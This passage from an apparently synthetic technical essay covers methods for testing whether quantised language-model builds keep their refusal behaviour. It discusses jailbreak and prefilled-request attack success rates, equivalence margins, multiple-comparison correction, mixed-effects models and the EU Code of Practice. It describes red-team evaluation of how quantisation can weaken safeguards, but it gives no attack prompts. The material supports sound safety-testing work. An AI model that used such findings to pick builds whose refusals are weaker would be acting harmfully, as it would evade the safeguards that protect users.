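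The same calculation limits what can be concluded from Kaya's reassuring result for Q4_K_M. The build's churn and shift give a 90% interval of about −4.0 to +1.5 points for Qwen2.5-3B, which passes, and about −0.3 to +5.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, which just fails. Kaya's finding of no significant shift is correct, but "Q4_K_M matches the original" would be slightly too strong for Llama.

With 12% churn and a 5-point margin, a build with no true shift needs about 410 prompts for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true shift of 2 points needs about 820.

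A fixed margin can also be too wide when the original rarely complies. When Kaya sent Qwen2.5-3B the harmful requests with no prefilled opening, the original complied with 9 of the 562 and the 4-bit build with 24. The shift is 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 4.3, so the build passes the 5-point test. Yet it complied more than two and a half times as often, a significant increase even after correction for multiple tests. For an original with an ASR of 2%, a margin of 1 point would make more sense, though the test would need about 1,700 prompts even if the churn were only 2%. The tester should set the margin after measuring the original and before seeing the build's results.

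Equal rates can also hide a difference in stability. Kaya sampled three replies to each prefilled request and measured how much the labels varied for each one. The variance rose from 0.075 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build, while the smaller rise in Llama's could be noise. Prasad and Pal recommend reporting this kind of stability for any safety claim at a higher temperature. Even among Larsen's plain harmful requests, 14.3% fell below his threshold for a stable response.

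### Correcting for many builds

If a tester compares 20 builds that haven't changed, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or below. It works on the sorted p-values:

1. Multiply the smallest p-value by the number of tests.
2. Multiply the next smallest by one less than that, and so on.
3. Stop at the first result above 0.05. Treat that test and all the remaining ones as not significant.

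Kaya made four comparisons with GGUF builds. The smallest p-value was 0.027, for Llama-3.2-3B's Q8_0 build. Correcting for four comparisons gives 0.027 × 4 = 0.11, so none was significant. The tester has to decide which tests belong together before seeing the results. Otherwise they could easily make a favoured result significant by putting it in a smaller group.

The claim "All of our builds match their originals" requires every build to pass its own equivalence test, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it does need more prompts. If 18 unchanged builds each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is only about 2%. Raising each build's chance to 99% takes about 855 prompts per build at 12% churn, and all 18 would then pass about 83% of the time. These figures assume the builds' results are independent.

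### Results for each family before any pooled figure

In Kaya's prefilled test, pooling the three models gives 112 prompts on which only the original's reply was harmful and 138 on which only the 4-bit build's was. The pooled shift is +1.5 points, with p = 0.11. The separate results are quite different:

| Model | Harmful only from original | Harmful only from 4-bit build | Shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
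| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 68 | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 | 52 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27 | 18 | −1.6 |
| Pooled | 112 | 138 | +1.5 |

Anyone who saw only the last row would probably conclude that 4-bit quantisation had no clear effect, because Llama's 104 changed labels show no overall direction and Qwen3-4B's shift partly cancels Qwen2.5-3B's.

Kadadekar gives the same warning about correlations and links it to Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups weakens or reverses a trend found within them. A pooled correlation between quality and refusal can look reassuring even when the correlation has the opposite sign in at least one model.

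A significant shift in family X and a non-significant one in family Y don't show that the families differ. To show that, the tester needs a confidence interval for the interaction, which is the difference between the two shifts. If the changes in the two families are roughly independent, this difference has about twice the variance of a single shift, so at 12% churn, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 750 prompts, compared with 375 for a 5-point shift in one family.

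### When a mixed-effects model helps

A mixed-effects model can estimate an average format effect and how much that effect varies between families. For prompt i and family f, one version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β·Q + u_f + v_f·Q + w_i

where p is the chance of a harmful reply and Q is 0 for the original and 1 for the build. β is the average effect of the format, u_f is how vulnerable the family is at 16 bits, v_f is how far the format's effect in that family differs from the average, and w_i is how easily the prompt succeeds. The terms u, v and w are random effects, which means that the model treats the tested families and prompts as samples from larger populations.

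The term v_f matters most here and is easy to leave out. Leaving it out means assuming that the format has the same effect in every family. Six families with 400 prompts each then count as 2,400 tests of one effect, which makes the interval for β too narrow.

A few families don't provide enough information to estimate how much v_f varies. Kaya's three prefilled shifts have a standard deviation of about 4 points. If families generally vary this much, and the tester has to estimate the variation from the same data, the 95% intervals for the average shift and for the shift in one new family have the approximate half-widths shown in the table.

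| Families tested | Average shift | Shift in a new family |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | ±36 points | ±62 points |
| 3 | ±10 | ±20 |
| 6 | ±4.2 | ±11 |
| 10 | ±2.9 | ±9.5 |
| 20 | ±1.9 | ±8.6 |

With two or three families, the tester can learn almost nothing from the model about families in general. Banterhearts acknowledges this problem in its synthesis, where two Llama models were too few to estimate how much models differ. With about ten families, the average becomes useful. The second column improves much more slowly, because adding families doesn't reduce the real differences between them. Someone choosing a build for an untested family needs that column, which never gets close to a 5-point margin.

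A reasonable approach is to report results for each family separately when there are fewer than about six, and to add a mixed-effects model when there are ten or more. With six to nine families, the mixed-effects model can be a useful supplement, particularly if some combinations are missing. It still assumes that the tested families resemble a random sample, which a list of popular models usually doesn't.

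### Claims and the minimum evidence for each

The table lists the minimum evidence each claim needs. The figures of three builds and six lineages are judgement calls, and the other requirements follow from the sources of error described in earlier sections. Every comparison also needs the control procedure for engines, templates and settings.

| Claim | Families | Builds | Attacks | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
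| This build matches its original | One | The exact file, identified by its hash | Direct requests and written jailbreaks, plus matched harmless prompts | The original, run twice, and an 8-bit null |
| This format preserves refusal in this model | One | At least three, with different tools, publishers or calibration texts | The same | The same, in each engine |
| This family is robust | One, at every size and generation the claim covers | The originals and the most-downloaded builds | The same, plus an attack tuned on each version | An ASR limit set in advance |
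| Family X is more robust than family Y | Two, at similar sizes | Both originals, and both families in any format the claim names | Untuned attacks, or attacks tuned separately with equal effort | Direct requests, and human labels for both families |
| This attack or defence works generally | At least six lineages that played no part in its development | The original and a 4-bit build of each | For a defence, several attacks, including one adapted to it | The same prompts without the attack or defence, plus harmless prompts for a defence |

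The wording should not go further than the test. These are invented examples:

| Claim | Wording that the evidence could support |
|---|---|
| This build matches its original | "In llama.cpp, this file's ASR was within 5 points of the original's on each of two prompt sets, and so was its refusal rate on harmless prompts." |
| This format preserves refusal in this model | "Three Q4_K_M builds of this model, from different publishers, each passed a 5-point equivalence test." |
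| This family is robust | "The 4B, 9B and 27B models each had an ASR below 5% against these three attacks, at 16 bits and as Q4_K_M." |
| Family X is more robust than family Y | "At 16 bits, X's ASR was 12 points lower than Y's on the same 400 jailbreak prompts (95% interval 7 to 17)." |
| This attack or defence works generally | "The defence lowered ASR in nine of ten new lineages and raised over-refusal in three." |

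Three builds is a low minimum for a claim about a format. The bound for families also applies to builds, so finding no shift in three builds would still be consistent with a shift in 63% of all such builds.

A robustness claim needs the upper end of the confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) to be below the limit, not just the measured ASR. If none of 400 attempts succeed, the upper end is about 0.9%. If 16 succeed, the measured ASR is 4%, but the upper end is about 6.4%, so the result would fail a 5% limit.

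A comparison of two families also uses McNemar's test, which pairs each prompt's label from X with its label from Y. Pairing controls for differences between prompts, but it doesn't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one family's replies.

### Two published rules of thumb

Prasad and Pal's rule is that INT4 and INT8 quantisation can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. This is a conditional claim about formats across many models. For INT4, it rests on the seven of nine models whose ASR didn't rise, and on one clear failure in the model with the weakest baseline.

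Seven out of nine is encouraging, but if the models were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all such models would run from 40% to 97%. The condition has less support, because a single failure can't establish that strong models are safe. Even if the failure had nothing to do with baseline strength, there was an 11% chance that the weakest of the nine models would have been the one to fail.

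"Strongly aligned" also needs a definition that specifies an attack. At 16 bits, Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B refused over 98% of direct requests but complied with 48.5% of the jailbreak prompts in the development set, so it would count as strong on the first test and weak on the second. Its default 4-bit build complied more than two and a half times as often as the 16-bit model on direct requests, the test where the 16-bit model looked strong.

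To fit the evidence, the rule would need to name AWQ, the only INT4 method it is based on: "The AWQ INT4 build's ASR was no higher than the original's in seven of nine models, but it nearly doubled in one weak model." This result is a good reason to try an AWQ build, but the build still needs its own test.

Kadadekar calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor", not a blanket pass. The rule rests on six builds, none of which the approval procedure rejected.

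The audit gives little reason to put the floor at Q5_K_M instead of Q4_K_M. The largest change in the judge's refusal rate was 2.73 points for both formats, and they differ only in that one Q4_K_M build was rejected. If the two formats were equally risky, a single rejected build among their twelve would have been Q4_K_M half the time.

The audit also does not establish that the Q5_K_M builds match their originals. A change of 2.73 points is apparently 6 replies out of 220. If the churn was 12%, the 90% interval for that build would extend to a change of about 6.6 points, so the build would fail a 5-point test. Some of the changes are also relative to Q8_0 builds, not originals. The evidence supports a claim like "Six Q5_K_M builds of models up to 7.6 billion parameters showed no large change in refusal." Q5_K_M is a sensible format to try first, but using that rule to skip the test would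 require evidence from more builds and about twice as many prompts.

### Answering the cost objection

An obvious objection is that nobody has time for all this. A full comparison of six families, five formats (the original, an 8-bit null and three 4-bit builds), three attacks and 400 prompts needs

6 × 5 × 3 × 400 = 36,000 replies

Five replies per prompt would raise this to 180,000. A set of 400 harmless prompts would add another third to either figure.

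Testing takes less computing time than one might expect from these numbers. Kaya's study took about 108 hours of logged computing time, including building and judging, on one Apple laptop chip with 16 GB of memory. Xu and colleagues offer an audit of key-value cache settings that they say takes 35 minutes. It doesn't replace a test of quantised weights, but it suggests that a narrow test can fit into an ordinary release process.

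Most testers also don't need the full grid. Someone who wants to approve one build can run that build, its original and an 8-bit null on three attacks, which takes 3 × 3 × 400 = 3,600 replies. For a larger comparison, testing in stages puts most of the effort where a shift seems likely:

| Stage | What runs | Replies |
|---|---|---:|
| 1. Screen | 6 families × 5 formats × 3 attacks × 100 prompts | 9,000 |
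| 2. Confirm | 12 versions × 3 attacks × 400 new prompts | 14,400 |
| 3. Repeat | 4 versions × 1 attack × 400 prompts × 4 more replies | 6,400 |
| Total | | 29,800 |

The 12 versions in the second stage are six 4-bit builds from three families, plus each family's original and 8-bit null. The four in the last stage are two builds with confirmed shifts and their originals. The numbers will vary with the screen's results, but this example needs about a sixth of the 180,000 replies.

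The screen also finds broken builds and attacks that never succeed, and it estimates churn. For example, the tester could continue testing any build that shifts by at least 7 points on any attack. At 12% churn, a single comparison would flag about 85% of true 10-point shifts but only a third of 5-point ones. Eighteen 4-bit builds and three attacks make 54 comparisons, so about three would be false alarms if nothing had changed.

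The screen doesn't test for equivalence, so a tester who wants to claim that a build matches its original has to put the build through the second stage, even if the screen didn't flag it. The most-downloaded builds probably belong in the second stage anyway.

The second stage needs new prompts because the screen, like Kaya's development set, can overstate the shifts it selects. The second-stage results should be enough to support the claim without the screening data.

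### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union's code for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. It therefore doesn't cover most models that people run on laptops.

That chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. None of them mentions quantised builds by name, but several requirements bear on them:

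- Safety measures must be robust enough against jailbreaks, given how the developer releases and distributes the model.
- The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions it makes available, including differences in their risks and safety measures.
- The report must explain how test scores compare across those versions.

A developer that publishes its own 4-bit build alongside the original seems to be releasing two versions, so these requirements plausibly cover both. The chapter doesn't set a margin or a number of prompts for comparing them.

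Builds by volunteers are a harder case, because the commitments bind only the developers who sign them. Samwald and colleagues list watching software repositories among the ways to monitor a model after release, which could alert the developer to a popular third-party build. They also ask developers to give outside evaluators access to the most capable version of a model and to the one with the fewest safety measures. A quantised copy will rarely be either, so a developer could meet that requirement without evaluators testing the file that most people download.
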